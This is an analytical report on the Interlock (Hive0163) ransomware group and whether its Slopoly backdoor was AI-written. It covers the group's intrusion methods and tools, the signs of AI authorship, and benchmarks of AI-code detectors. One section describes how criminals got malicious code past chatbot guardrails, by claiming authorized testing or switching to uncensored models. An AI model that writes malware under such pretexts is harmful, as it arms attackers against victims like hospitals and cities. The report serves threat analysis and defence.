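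IBM later found more evidence of a connection. Attackers from both gangs use the Supper backdoor, which closely resembles InterlockRAT. Earlier versions of Supper also deleted themselves using the same small file as Interlock ransomware. But the gangs prefer different downloaders and crypters, and IBM says exactly how they are related is still unknown. The overlaps would look much the same whether one developer had sold tools to both gangs or one gang had split from the other.

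Some of the developers of Interlock's tools appear to have been active before the gang's first known attacks in late September 2024. IBM traces the JunkFiction crypter to May 2024 and Supper to July 2024, and the first Supper samples already used JunkFiction.

The link to ITG23 is weaker. ITG23 is X-Force's label for the criminals behind the TrickBot malware and the Conti ransomware. In March, X-Force said it suspected a relationship between Hive0163 and former ITG23 crypter developers. The main evidence in the June report is that copies of Supper used an ITG23 crypter called Dave. Rhysida and Interlock both use Supper, so this doesn't show which of them dealt with ITG23's people, and IBM's conclusion is about Rhysida rather than Interlock.

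Interlock also depends on suppliers for access. IBM repeatedly links Interlock's infections to one traffic distribution system, which Recorded Future calls TAG-124 and others call KongTuke or LandUpdate808. Rhysida's operators used the same system in May 2024. Another supplier is the group behind SocGholish, malware that probably gave Interlock access to a victim in January 2025. Police from several countries began hunting for the SocGholish group in June 2026, according to a Dutch police notice cited by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. New posts were still appearing on Interlock's leak site more than two months later.

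### From fake updates to a city government

Forescout, a security company, divides Interlock's first year into three phases: emergence (September and October 2024), expansion (until January 2025) and maturity (from February 2025). At first the group used a basic PowerShell backdoor, mainly to steal passwords. Visitors to hacked local news sites, small-business sites and community forums saw prompts to update Chrome or Teams, and those who accepted installed the malware. One version of the fake installer also downloaded the real program, so victims had less reason to be suspicious.

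In February 2025 the attackers began imitating software for connecting to office networks, such as FortiClient and Cisco AnyConnect. People who install these programs often have access to a company network, so they were probably more valuable targets than a random Chrome user. The group kept using fake installers alongside ClickFix. In one incident, IBM saw the attackers visit their own fake Teams download site from inside the victim's network to fetch the malware, which let IBM link that campaign to Hive0163 with high confidence.

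DaVita, a large American dialysis provider, disclosed a ransomware attack in April 2025. The attackers encrypted parts of its network and got into a laboratory database containing patients' personal information. The US health department's website listed 2.7 million people as affected, according to Claims Journal's *Ransomware Attack at DaVita Impacted 2.7 Million People* (2025). The attack cost DaVita about $13.5 million in the second quarter, not counting lost business, as MedTech Dive reported from a securities filing. DaVita continued to treat patients. The main evidence linking the attack to Interlock is the group's own claim of responsibility, which TechTarget reported. For the May attack on Kettering Health, an Ohio health system, the evidence also includes Kettering's statement that it had reason to believe Interlock was responsible.

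On July 22, 2025, CISA, the FBI, the US health department and a body that shares threat information among state and local governments issued a joint advisory on Interlock, AA25-203A. It drew on FBI investigations as recent as June. The agencies had seen the group encrypt virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server, but not workstations or physical servers, and warned that this could change. Organisations often run many important systems as virtual machines, so encrypting them can stop most of their work.

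The agencies describe the attackers as opportunistic, whereas AWS says they have historically targeted sectors where disruption creates the most pressure to pay. Education accounts for the largest share of their activity. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the attackers can infect whoever visits a hacked website and then choose which infected networks are worth more effort. Schools may also be frequent victims because many have weak defences.

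The city government of St. Paul, Minnesota, discovered an attack on July 25, three days after the advisory. The governor called in the National Guard. On August 11 the city said that Interlock had taken 43 gigabytes, or about 0.03%, of the city's 153 terabytes of data, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul doesn’t pay ransom for cyberattack*. Most of the files the attackers posted online came from a shared drive in the Parks and Recreation Department.

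The city did not pay. Mayor Melvin Carter said officials had asked the attackers to show what they had taken, and the attackers ended the conversation, according to MPR News' *Hackers post some St. Paul files online after city refuses to pay* (2025). Carter also said the city was unlikely to lose access to its data, and that the FBI and the National Guard had advised against paying. In its presentation to state legislators later that month, the City of Saint Paul (2025) credited its regular backups but declined to discuss attribution publicly during the criminal investigation. Of the three big American cases, this one has the best public evidence of Interlock's involvement, because the city named the group and the group posted the city's files.

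St. Paul refused to pay, and by October 22, almost three months after the attack, it had restored only 75% of its systems, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025).

### How many victims

By July 2025, H-ISAC had counted 51 Interlock attacks, 7 of them in the health sector. The research firm Comparitech counted 33 over roughly the same period, 16 confirmed and 17 unconfirmed, according to ITPro's *Interlock ransomware gang is ramping up activity, CISA warns*. Interlock claimed about 80 victims on its leak site in 2025, according to IBM. RansomLook's *Interlock*, a page that tracks the site automatically, showed 123 posts by August 31, 2026, including four from the previous 30 days, one of them posted that day. H-ISAC also listed the group as active that August.

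Leak-site counts depend on what the criminals choose to publish. A gang normally lists victims who refuse to pay, so a company that pays quickly may never appear. If a quarter of Interlock's victims had paid and the group had listed all the others once, 123 posts would mean 164 victims. The count also misses attacks that defenders stopped before the extortion. IBM found a password-stealing tool on one of the group's servers, prepared for a named employee of a company that was not on the leak site. That company may have paid, stopped the attack, or never been broken into. The count could also be too high, because gangs can exaggerate and a post doesn't prove that an attack succeeded.

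With those limits, the numbers give a rough test of X-Force's expectation that AI will mainly increase the volume of attacks. Eighty victims in 2025 is just under seven a month. Subtracting those 80 from RansomLook's total leaves 43 posts for late 2024 and the first eight months of 2026 combined, so the 2026 rate can't have been much above five a month. Interlock's leak site therefore shows no surge after Slopoly. But IBM and RansomLook may count differently, and the site would list fewer victims if more of them paid.

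### What AWS found on the group's server

On March 4, 2026, Cisco disclosed a critical flaw in its Secure Firewall Management Center, the software administrators use to control Cisco firewalls. The flaw, CVE-2026-20131, let an attacker run code over the network with full control of the machine and without a password. AWS runs a worldwide network of honeypots, decoy servers that attract attackers and record what they do. After Cisco's announcement, AWS researchers searched those records for earlier attempts to exploit the flaw and found some dating back to January 26.

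Interlock had therefore been using a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. AWS says the group had a head start of 36 days, though by the calendar it was 37. CJ Moses, who wrote the AWS report, also calls it "a week's head start", which fits neither figure. Sophos says only that the group was using the flaw two weeks before Cisco acknowledged it. AWS's date seems better, since it comes from recorded traffic. According to The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure*, Cisco confirmed on the day AWS published its findings that attackers had exploited the flaw.

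The honeypots recorded attempts to run Java code, each with two web addresses. One address supplied settings for the exploit. A hacked machine would upload a particular file to the other, so the attackers could check whether the exploit had worked. AWS's researchers posed as a hacked machine by uploading the file themselves. The attackers then sent commands to download and run a Linux program.

This program came from the server where the group had accidentally exposed its tools. The attackers had sorted the tools into a separate folder for each target, which they also used to send tools out and bring files back. AWS attributed the operation to Interlock based on the ransom note inside the program, the negotiation page it led to, and the way it identified each victim. The note also threatened victims with fines under data protection laws, as Interlock's notes often do.

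Besides the paired JavaScript and Java backdoors, AWS found tools for most stages of an attack:

- A PowerShell script took an inventory of each Windows computer, including its software, virtual machines, saved browser passwords and remote-desktop logins. It stored the results in a shared folder under the computer's name, which suggests that the attackers ran it across whole networks.
- Another backdoor ran entirely in the memory of a Java web server. It left no file on the disk for antivirus software to scan, and it waited for encrypted commands hidden in ordinary web requests.
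- A setup script turned rented Linux servers into relays that hid where the attackers' traffic came from. Every five minutes the relay erased its own logs.
- The group also had copies of Certify, which finds weaknesses in how a Windows network issues digital certificates, and Volatility, which investigators use to examine a computer's memory. Attackers can use Volatility to extract passwords.

This is careful work, apart from the mistake that exposed the server. AWS does not say how many organisations Interlock broke into through the Cisco flaw. It saw no sign that the campaign involved AWS infrastructure or customers' systems on AWS.

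AWS also estimated where the attackers work. Its analysts collected timestamps from the attacks, the server and the recovered files, then tested which time zone would give the most plausible human day. The best fit was UTC+3, which would mean activity started at about 8:30 a.m., peaked between noon and 6 p.m., and stopped overnight from about 12:30 a.m. AWS had 75–80% confidence in this estimate.

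The Record notes that UTC+3 covers Moscow and several Middle Eastern countries. It also covers Turkey and much of East Africa, so the estimate does not identify a country. The estimate also depends on the attackers keeping fairly normal hours, since people who start work late would appear to live further west than they do.

### A capable group with a mediocre script

A Sophos investigation from March 2026 describes a more ordinary break-in by the group. An employee looking for Microsoft business software followed a link from ChatGPT to a reputable website. The attackers had apparently hacked the site and added a ClickFix trap, which tricks visitors into pasting and running a malicious command. The employee pasted the command 13 seconds after the computer first contacted the malicious server. The attackers made sure the malware would restart, then left the machine alone for about a day.

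When they came back, they used an exploit to gain more control of the computer and looked for privileged accounts whose passwords they could crack. They reached a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a Windows network, just over 26 hours after the first infection. On the third day they created a scheduled task to restart a backdoor and named it after Windows' own disk-maintenance task, much as Slopoly's task imitated a Windows process. Eventually they stole data and locked the victim out of the software that ran its virtual machines. The company had mistakenly believed it had usable backups.

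One of the server addresses in this case, a domain posing as a browser updater, is also on AWS's list, which directly connects the two investigations. None of the addresses that X-Force published from the Slopoly case is on that list. The connection between Slopoly and the attackers who exploited the Cisco flaw therefore depends on the Interlock ransomware and the closely related backdoors. These are good evidence of one operation, but they don't show that the same individuals used Slopoly and exploited the flaw.

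Hive0163 was already a capable group when it used Slopoly, so the malware is not evidence for the common worry that AI will let novices carry out attacks that used to require experts. The people who installed Slopoly already had NodeSnake and InterlockRAT in the same network. At around the same time, others in the operation, or perhaps the same people, were exploiting a flaw that Cisco had not yet announced. IBM's June report calls the group "a sophisticated and highly capable adversary", though it also argues that cheap AI-generated malware makes less sophisticated attackers less dependent on specialists.

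Having the Cisco exploit is better evidence of money or connections than of skill, because gangs can buy exploits as well as discover them, and AWS doesn't explain how Interlock got this one. If X-Force is right about subclusters, a less experienced member may have made Slopoly. But that person would still have been working inside a gang with better backdoors, its own ransomware and an established way of collecting payment. Slopoly would give a novice working alone only a backdoor, and they would have to find the rest elsewhere.

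AWS's report does not mention AI. The group may still have used AI to write the tools on the server, since AWS describes what they do rather than how they were written. But much of Interlock's toolkit dates from 2024 and early 2025, so the group was already dangerous well before X-Force found any sign of AI in its code. Slopoly is more useful as evidence that an established gang would trust AI-written code in a live attack, but only if an LLM really wrote it.

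## Why X-Force judged the code likely AI-generated

X-Force had only the text of the script as evidence, and its report lists six signs that an LLM wrote it. Four are features of careful programming: extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurately named variables. The other two, an unused jitter function and comments that wrongly call the script "polymorphic", look more like lapses. X-Force published a picture of part of the code but no statistics, such as the share of lines that are comments, so outsiders can't easily measure Slopoly against other scripts.

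### Four signs of tidy code

Comments are notes for human readers, which the computer ignores. LLMs tend to write a lot of them, probably because they learned from tutorials and well-documented projects, and because AI companies train chat models to explain their answers. In Zorz's interview *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, says malicious scripts that look AI-written have a comment on each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. Commenting every function is good practice in ordinary software, but Kaye says malware authors don't do it. Kaye also warns that not all code with these features came from a model.

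*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written code in public projects with older human code from the same projects. Most of the differences were tiny, but the AI code had more comments. The study may exaggerate this difference because it found the AI code by searching for comments such as "by ChatGPT", and people who credit a chatbot in a comment may well comment more in general.

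Comments are also an easy sign to remove. For the dataset *MultiAIGCD* (2025), researchers told several models to leave comments out, and most of the resulting programs had none. The human programs had a median of one comment line, but a few had a huge number. Slopoly's author could be someone who comments that heavily, or could have written the comments for colleagues who had to maintain the code.

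The evidence on logging is mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o "over-logged" at a rate of nearly 83%, often by adding redundant entries at the start or end of a function. In the paper's own study of 4,550 code changes by AI agents, the agents modified logging less often than humans in 58.4% of projects. Where both added log entries, the agents added 30% more per 1,000 lines. None of the projects was written mainly in PowerShell.

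Slopoly's log also has an explanation that doesn't involve AI. In its August survey of AI-related malware, Unit 42 treats verbose debug logging, which "no operational threat actor would leave enabled", as a sign of test code. If Hive0163 was testing Slopoly, as X-Force suspects, the developer had a good reason to keep a detailed log, whether or not AI wrote the script.

Error handling is code that determines what a program does when a step fails. A chat model usually can't inspect the computer its code will run on, so it makes sense for that code to allow for many possible failures. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, from the security company Huntress, describes a PowerShell script from a June 2026 intrusion that tried five ways to find the server managing a network's logins. Huntress thinks a human would have picked the best one or two.

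But a backdoor needs error handling more than most programs do. It runs unattended on someone else's server, and if one failed connection crashes it, the attackers lose that channel until it restarts. Mao and colleagues found that error-handling problems made up a larger share of the automated warnings about AI code, but those warnings flag bad error handling, so they don't show that AI code contains more error handling.

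Models seem to favour long, descriptive names, at least in some languages. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), Java function names averaged about 19 characters when ChatGPT or a DeepSeek model wrote them and 14 when people did. In Python the gap was small or absent. However, the length of function names is only loosely related to the accuracy of variable names. Programming courses also teach people to choose descriptive names, and PowerShell's own commands have names like "Get-Process", so a PowerShell script is likely to be fairly readable whoever wrote it.

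These studies all compare AI code with ordinary software, which is written for others to understand. Malware developers often want their code to be hard to understand, and NodeSnake's deliberately scrambled theirs. Tidy code is therefore more surprising in malware than in a public project, which supports X-Force's judgment. But a criminal could still have written tidy code without AI, or started from someone else's well-documented template.

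### An unused function and an inflated label

X-Force suggests that the unused jitter function came from repeated prompting. The model might have added the function when a user asked for random timing, then dropped the line that called it while rewriting the main loop for a later request. A user who checked only that the script ran wouldn't have noticed. Something similar happened in TuxBot, software for running a network of hijacked devices. Its developer relied heavily on an LLM, and Unit 42, which obtained the source code, found 16 finished device-exploitation functions that no other part of the program called.

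People also leave unused code behind, and research conflicts on whether they do so more than AI. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares almost 800,000 pairs of functions, lists unused parameters and leftover debugging code among the typical faults of AI code. Mao and colleagues found that unused or ineffective code made up 51.0% of warnings about human code and 44.6% of warnings about AI code. Human code also had more warnings overall, so this works out to roughly 6.9 such warnings per 1,000 lines of human code and 4.5 per 1,000 lines of AI code.

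The difference may come from the kind of code each study examined. The first study looked at single functions that models wrote on request, while Mao and colleagues looked at code that developers had accepted into real projects, perhaps after cleaning it up. If nobody cleaned up Slopoly's code, the first study is more relevant.

A human author could have copied the unused jitter function from another backdoor, or started to add jitter and lost interest. Unused code can also be deliberate. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes CANFAIL, malware used by hackers linked to Russia, in which LLM-written comments label whole blocks as unused filler. The filler hides the malicious parts. One jitter function would hide very little, so this explanation doesn't fit Slopoly.

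X-Force calls the "polymorphic" comment a "strong indicator" of AI generation and says AI-generated software is typically described as more advanced than it is. An LLM can easily produce this mismatch when a user asks for a polymorphic client, because it can repeat the phrase in a heading and then write an ordinary client without checking that the two match. In TuxBot, for example, the comments describe password protection with Argon2id, a well-regarded method, but the code uses a different method and formats the result to look like Argon2id.

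But criminals also exaggerate, and a human programmer may write an ambitious heading and never build the feature. The "polymorphic" label still seems the best of X-Force's six signs, because a programmer who could write a working backdoor would probably know what the word means.

### More direct traces in other malware

TuxBot's source code contains much stronger evidence of AI authorship than anything X-Force describes. The developer left the model's working notes in the comments, including remarks about what "the user" wanted and the line "I created them so I should know?" A human programmer would have little apparent reason to write that. The security company Arctic Wolf studied more than 22,000 files with signs of AI use and found numbered citation markers in the middle of malicious code. DeepSeek's chatbot inserts these markers when it has searched the web, and the malware developers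 had evidently pasted them in along with the code.

It is less certain that AI wrote the script Huntress found, though Huntress calls it "undeniably AI-generated". The script's title ended in "FULLY FIXED", as if the attacker had kept sending errors back to a chatbot, and it contained an example server name that nobody had replaced. But a script copied from a forum could have the same title and placeholder. Kaye takes placeholder names as a sign that the author got the code from somewhere else, which could be a website or an LLM.

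X-Force mentions no working notes, citation markers or placeholders in Slopoly, so its conclusion depends on several weaker signs adding up.

### How far weak signs add up

How strongly the signs together suggest AI generation depends on whether they are independent. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones for malware.

Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 malicious scripts, and each of four signs appears in 60% of the AI scripts and 20% of the human ones. Suppose also that the signs are independent within each group, so that, for example, an AI script with thorough comments is no more likely than any other AI script to have thorough logging. All four signs then appear in $0.6^4$, or 13%, of the AI scripts and $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, of the human ones. That is about 130 AI scripts and 14 human ones, so a script with all four signs has a 90%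 chance of being AI-written.

If all four signs come from a single habit, such as tidiness, a script has either all of them or none. Then 600 AI scripts and 1,800 human scripts have all four, and the chance that a script with all four is AI-generated is only 25%.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and each independent sign multiplies the odds by 3:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^4 = 9 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{1}{9}\times 3 = \frac{1}{3}$$

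Odds of 9 to 1 are a 90% chance, and odds of 1 to 3 are a 25% chance.

Slopoly is probably somewhere in between. Someone who comments thoroughly is also likely to choose clear names and handle errors, so X-Force's four tidy signs may be little stronger as evidence than one. The unused function and the inflated label have less to do with tidiness. Counting the four tidy signs as one and the other two separately gives odds of 27 to 9, or a 75% chance that the code is AI-generated. That would fit the word "likely", but it is a generous estimate, because a careless programmer could easily have produced both lapses. A single trace that is 100 times as common in AI code would alone raise the chance from 10% to 92%. The working notes in TuxBot may well be that kind of trace.

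The answer also depends on the starting chance, which rises as more criminals use AI to write code:

| Starting chance | Four independent signs | Four signs of one habit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 25% |
| 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 92% |

If AI already writes 80% of such scripts, X-Force's verdict is more likely to be right but less informative. Guessing "AI" without opening the file would be right 80% of the time, and four signs that all reflect one habit raise that by only 12 percentage points, to 92%. The finding would also be less informative about Hive0163, since using an LLM would no longer distinguish it from other gangs.

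Nobody knows the right starting probability for early 2026. In its annual incident report, Unit 42 says attackers moved to routine use of AI in 2025, which suggests that 10% could be too low. But Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of its files to known groups or targeted attacks, so most of them are weak evidence about established gangs like Hive0163. It also doesn't report how many files it searched, so its count can't be used to calculate the share of malware that AI wrote.

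### Did the attackers get past guardrails?

AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests and may add filters that block them. X-Force bases its claim that the attackers got past any such guardrails on the script's openly malicious variable names. Its report doesn't list those names, but the messages Slopoly sends include fields called "bot" and "bot_ip", and "bot" is a common word for an infected computer.

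The words "if present" in X-Force's sentence are important because some models have virtually no guardrails for an attacker to get past. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed logs of AI prompts that Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' own computers. One attacker gave up on a restricted model and switched to an uncensored version, which did the task without refusing.

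The attackers might also have asked the model for a remote-administration tool, which has many of the same functions as a backdoor, and changed the names afterwards to include "bot" and "C2". The names would then show what the attackers wanted but not what they told the model.

Even if a restricted model did write the script, getting it to do so may have taken less effort than "circumvented" suggests. Most of the attackers in the Talos logs told the model that they had permission. This can work because companies hire testers to attack their own systems, and those testers also need backdoors and C2 servers. TuxBot's developer got the code with a warning that it was for "educational and authorized security research only", and shipped it with the warning still in about 60 files.

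### Did a weaker model write it?

X-Force could be right that the script's quality points to a less advanced model, since better models generally write better code. But a model's output also depends on the request, and even an excellent model may return a simple PowerShell backdoor if that is what someone asks for. The user may have requested Slopoly's single C2 server and regular timing, or the model may have chosen them because the user didn't specify anything else.

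The user's skill also matters, and Biasini found that it largely determined what attackers got out of AI. Novices got tools that worked but did little and were hard to improve, while experts got sophisticated code by pushing the models further. Slopoly also worked but did little, so a novice with a strong model would explain the script about as well as an expert with a weak one. Hive0163 had skilled developers, but they may not have made Slopoly.

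TuxBot shows that finished malware can be much worse than what AI could have produced. Unit 42 repaired several of its broken features with a few prompts to an LLM. The researchers may have used a better model than the developer did, but they also knew what to ask for, and the developer hadn't checked the code.

Style might be a better guide than quality to which model wrote the code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* found that the faults typical of AI code were most pronounced in code from DeepSeek-Coder and least in code from OpenAI's models. Arctic Wolf sometimes had a simpler clue, because malware authors had left "deepseek" in the filename, but X-Force reports no such clue.

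X-Force's inference that Hive0163 used a weaker model may also weaken its inference that the attackers bypassed guardrails. X-Force expects most criminals to use free, anonymous services or models they run on their own machines. If Hive0163 used a weaker model of that kind, the model may have had few guardrails or none, and the malicious names would then not be evidence that the attackers bypassed any.

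### Unit 42's similar case

In the other ransomware case, which Unit 42 described in February 2026, the scripts spread the attackers' programs, coordinated their movement between machines and weakened security controls on hundreds of systems. Unit 42 noted the thorough comments, several variants built from the same template, and fallback logic, which tries another method when the first one fails.

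Unit 42 says these features were "consistent with AI-assisted development", which means only that AI could have produced them. This is a weaker claim than X-Force's "strongly suggests", and the softer wording seems right because Unit 42's evidence is no stronger than X-Force's. Programmers used templates and fallback methods long before LLMs, and anyone attacking hundreds of machines has good reason to use both.

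The two cases also support each other less than they seem to. Both companies treated heavy commenting as a sign of AI, and the fallback logic cited in one case is closely related to the error handling cited in the other. If human criminals write tidy scripts more often than analysts think, both judgements could be wrong for the same reason. A chat log or a seized computer from either case would be much better confirmation than another script with these features.

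### Written by AI, or with it?

"AI-generated" can describe different ways of working. Mao and colleagues reserve the term for code that came entirely from AI and use "AI-involved" for code that may mix AI and human work. They found the two hard to separate in real projects, so they settled for code that was "likely" AI-generated. X-Force wrote that an LLM developed Slopoly. The Hacker News wrote that it was developed "with the help of" one, a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

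A model might have written the whole script from a short request, or a person might have designed the backdoor and had a model write some of the functions, or a person might have edited a model's draft. Arctic Wolf found signs of mixed human and model work in NyxStealer, a password-stealing program that criminals sell to one another. Its code has the marks of an LLM, but its developers refined it over six generations.

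The two lapses suggest that nobody edited Slopoly carefully. An editor would probably have either used the jitter function or deleted it, and might have removed comments that explain the malware to anyone who finds it. If an LLM was involved, the attackers probably used much of its output unchanged.

The comments, clear names, logging and error handling are weaker evidence, because a model can add them to code it didn't write. A criminal could paste an old backdoor into a chatbot and ask it to clean up the code. If the chatbot added all four, X-Force would have found the same signs in a program that a person had designed and mostly written. Hive0163 would then have saved some tidying but very little development time.

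## How well AI-written code can be recognised

Researchers have tested AI-code detectors on large collections of programs whose origin they knew, whereas X-Force did not know Slopoly's origin. Most of the detectors are small language models trained on labelled examples to tell human code from AI code. They do very well on code that resembles their training examples and much worse on other code.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar code

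Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, collected two million code samples in nine programming languages, including the output of 77 AI models. They gave the detectors three tasks:

- deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a sample
- naming the family of models that wrote it, such as Llama or Gemini
- sorting samples into human code, AI code, mixed code (human code that a model rewrote or completed) and disguised code (the work of a model that researchers had prompted or trained to imitate a person).

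The benchmark scores each task by macro-F1. For AI code, precision ($P$) is the share of samples labelled AI that really were AI, and recall ($R$) is the share of all AI samples that the detector caught. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Judging by the published baselines, about 78% of the samples in the human-or-AI test were human-written. A detector that labelled everything human would be right 78% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.88 for human code and 0 for AI code, giving a macro-F1 of 0.44. Random guessing scores 0.46, and labelling everything AI scores 0.18.

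For the human-or-AI task, the detectors trained on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++. The test added other languages, as well as research code and general-purpose software.

| Test code | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Puzzle solutions, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Puzzle solutions, new language | 0.42 |
| Other programs, familiar language | 0.20 |
| Other programs, new language | 0.21 |

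The kind of program affected how well AI-written code could be recognised more than the programming language did. Orel and colleagues point out that coding style varies with purpose. For example, research code often has long explanatory comments, while puzzle solutions have few.

These averages include some very weak detectors, but no detector trained for the task beat random guessing over the whole test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got the best score, 0.62, when asked to reason step by step about a subset of the samples. Most of the errors seem to have been human code labelled as AI. Six of the simpler detectors scored exactly 0.18, the score a detector would get by labelling every sample as AI. Every detector misjudged certain human samples, but at least one detector recognised each AI sample.

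### Comments can mislead in both directions

SemEval, an annual series of language technology research competitions, set similar tasks in 2026 as its Task 13. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) report a macro-F1 of 0.70 for telling human from AI code, which ranked 10th of 81 submissions. Their detector scored 0.48 with its normal settings, slightly worse than guessing. It improved when they let it label code as AI only at 100% confidence, which suggests that it had also been flagging too much human code.

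The detector in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) scored 0.993 on code like its training data and 0.845 on the test. It wrongly flagged 24% of the human code as AI and missed 6% of the AI code. The paper gives one example of each error, and both involve commenting style. The detector labelled a person's two-line function as AI, apparently because it was concise and had no comments. It labelled a heavily commented GPT-4 function as human, apparently because it looked like a human-written tutorial, whereas X-Force treated extensive comments as a sign of AI.

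Two examples can't show how often this happens, and comments do contain useful evidence. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only two measurements, the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in comments that are verbs. It scored 0.66. Detectors the team built on large pretrained code models scored 0.95 to 0.98 on familiar code but only 0.25 to 0.49 on a sample of the test data.

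Yotkova and colleagues also found that ordinary prose mixed in with the code was a rare but much more reliable clue. In the training data, 10.3% of AI samples exceeded a high threshold for such prose, compared with only 0.1% of human samples, a difference of about 100 times. The working notes in TuxBot may be a similarly strong clue.

### False alarms on human code

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, checked their detector on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, when few programmers used AI. The detector uses two versions of a small code model, one trained further on AI code and the other on human code. For each token $x_t$, a word or fragment of code, it compares how likely each version considers that token after the preceding code:

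$$s_t = \log p_{\text{AI}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{human}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token's score is positive if the AI-trained version predicted it better. The simplest form of the detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a file and flags the file if the average exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 1% of human-written files in a separate set.

For whole files from before 2022, the false-alarm rate was 0.55% to 0.81%, depending on the version of the detector. It was 9% to 10% for blocks of 8 or 16 lines and 17% for single lines. The thresholds for lines and blocks were set separately, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. At the single-line rate, the detector would mark about 35 lines of a 200-line script written by a person as AI.

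Averaging over a whole file cancels out much of the noise, while a single line may be one that almost any programmer would write. An analyst who relies on one unused function or one odd comment is judging about as little code as this detector was when it made the most false alarms, but X-Force had the whole script to consider.

The rate also varied by language. One version of the detector flagged 4.3% of human-written files in Dart, a language for writing apps, compared with 0.55% overall. Shell scripts are probably the closest relatives of PowerShell in the study, and no version flagged more than 0.3% of the 382 shell files. That is mildly encouraging for PowerShell, but the study doesn't list it separately, and results for ordinary shell scripts may not apply to malware.

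Keeping false alarms low meant missing a lot of AI code. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written files, the simplest version of the detector caught 47% of AI-involved files on average across six kinds of AI use. It caught only 21% without the comments, which supports X-Force's decision to look at them.

Layout is a weaker clue than some results suggest. Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, reached an F1 of 0.97 on familiar code, largely thanks to indentation and other spacing. When Xu and colleagues tested spacing alone on their own files, it scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

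A detector can also become too closely fitted to the dataset it was trained on. One version of Xu and colleagues' detector caught 14.5% of the AI-involved files in an outside collection, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. After training on examples from that collection, it caught 94%. An off-the-shelf detector could therefore do badly on criminal PowerShell even if its published scores were excellent.

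### Mixed and disguised code

In AICD Bench's four-way task, the best detector scored 0.62, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing. It correctly labelled 77% of human samples and 78% of AI samples, but only 39% of mixed ones, and it mislabelled 58% of the mixed samples as fully AI-written. Skurla and colleagues' detector also did worst on mixed code.

The best detector labelled 72% of the disguised samples as disguised and only 7% as human-written. This is better than one might expect, but the disguised samples apparently came from the same sources as the training data, while many of the human and mixed samples came from new ones. Criminals may evade the detector more often if they disguise code in a new way.

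Xu and colleagues' detector had the opposite problem with mixed code, often missing the AI's contribution. It caught 79% of files that a model wrote from a specification, but only 12% of those where a model finished a person's file and 6% of those where it filled gaps inside one. These results probably differ from AICD Bench's because of how much human text remained. Many of AICD Bench's mixed samples were human programs that a model had rewritten, which can leave little of the original wording, while filling a gap leaves most of it.

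Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that AI was involved in a script, or odds of 1 to 9. At these rates, if the alternative to human authorship is that a model wrote the whole file, a positive result multiplies the odds by 79 (79% divided by 1%). The odds become 79 to 9, or a 90% chance. If the alternative is that a model only filled gaps, a positive result multiplies the odds by about 6, and the chance rises to about 39%.

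The error in AICD Bench is more relevant to Slopoly. If Hive0163 had only used a chatbot to tidy an old backdoor, a detector might well classify the result as fully AI-written, and an expert could make the same mistake.

### Naming the model

Detectors are worse at identifying which model wrote a piece of code. In AICD Bench, the best score any detector achieved for naming the model family was 0.33. That detector recognised human code almost perfectly and OpenAI's code 81% of the time, but the only OpenAI models in the benchmark were GPT-4o and its smaller version. It labelled more than half of the Gemini samples as Gemma, another Google family. It identified only 7% of DeepSeek's code, the worst result for any family, even though other research has found that DeepSeek-Coder's typical faults are unusually pronounced.

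Detectors did even worse on models whose code was not in their training data. The average score across detectors was 0.15 for models included in training and 0.05 for new models from the same families.

The SemEval results were similar. Skurla and colleagues scored 0.40. Chauhan and Nur's first system labelled nearly every sample as human. Since 88% of the samples were human, it was right 88% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.09. Giving more weight to the rare classes raised its macro-F1 to 0.35 on validation data. Chauhan and Nur suggest that models write similar code because they learn from much of the same public code, have similar designs, and solve puzzles that have few good solutions.

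Narrower studies have had more encouraging results. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports high accuracy in identifying which model wrote a piece of JavaScript, and *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) attempts the same for C programs. Researchers can generate almost unlimited samples from each model they want to recognise, which they can't do with human programmers. But investigators of a real attack don't know which models to consider, and may leave out the right one.

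X-Force was therefore sensible not to name a model. It did suggest that the model was "less advanced", but these tests don't measure whether anyone can judge a model's quality from the code it writes.

### A search for AI in Android malware

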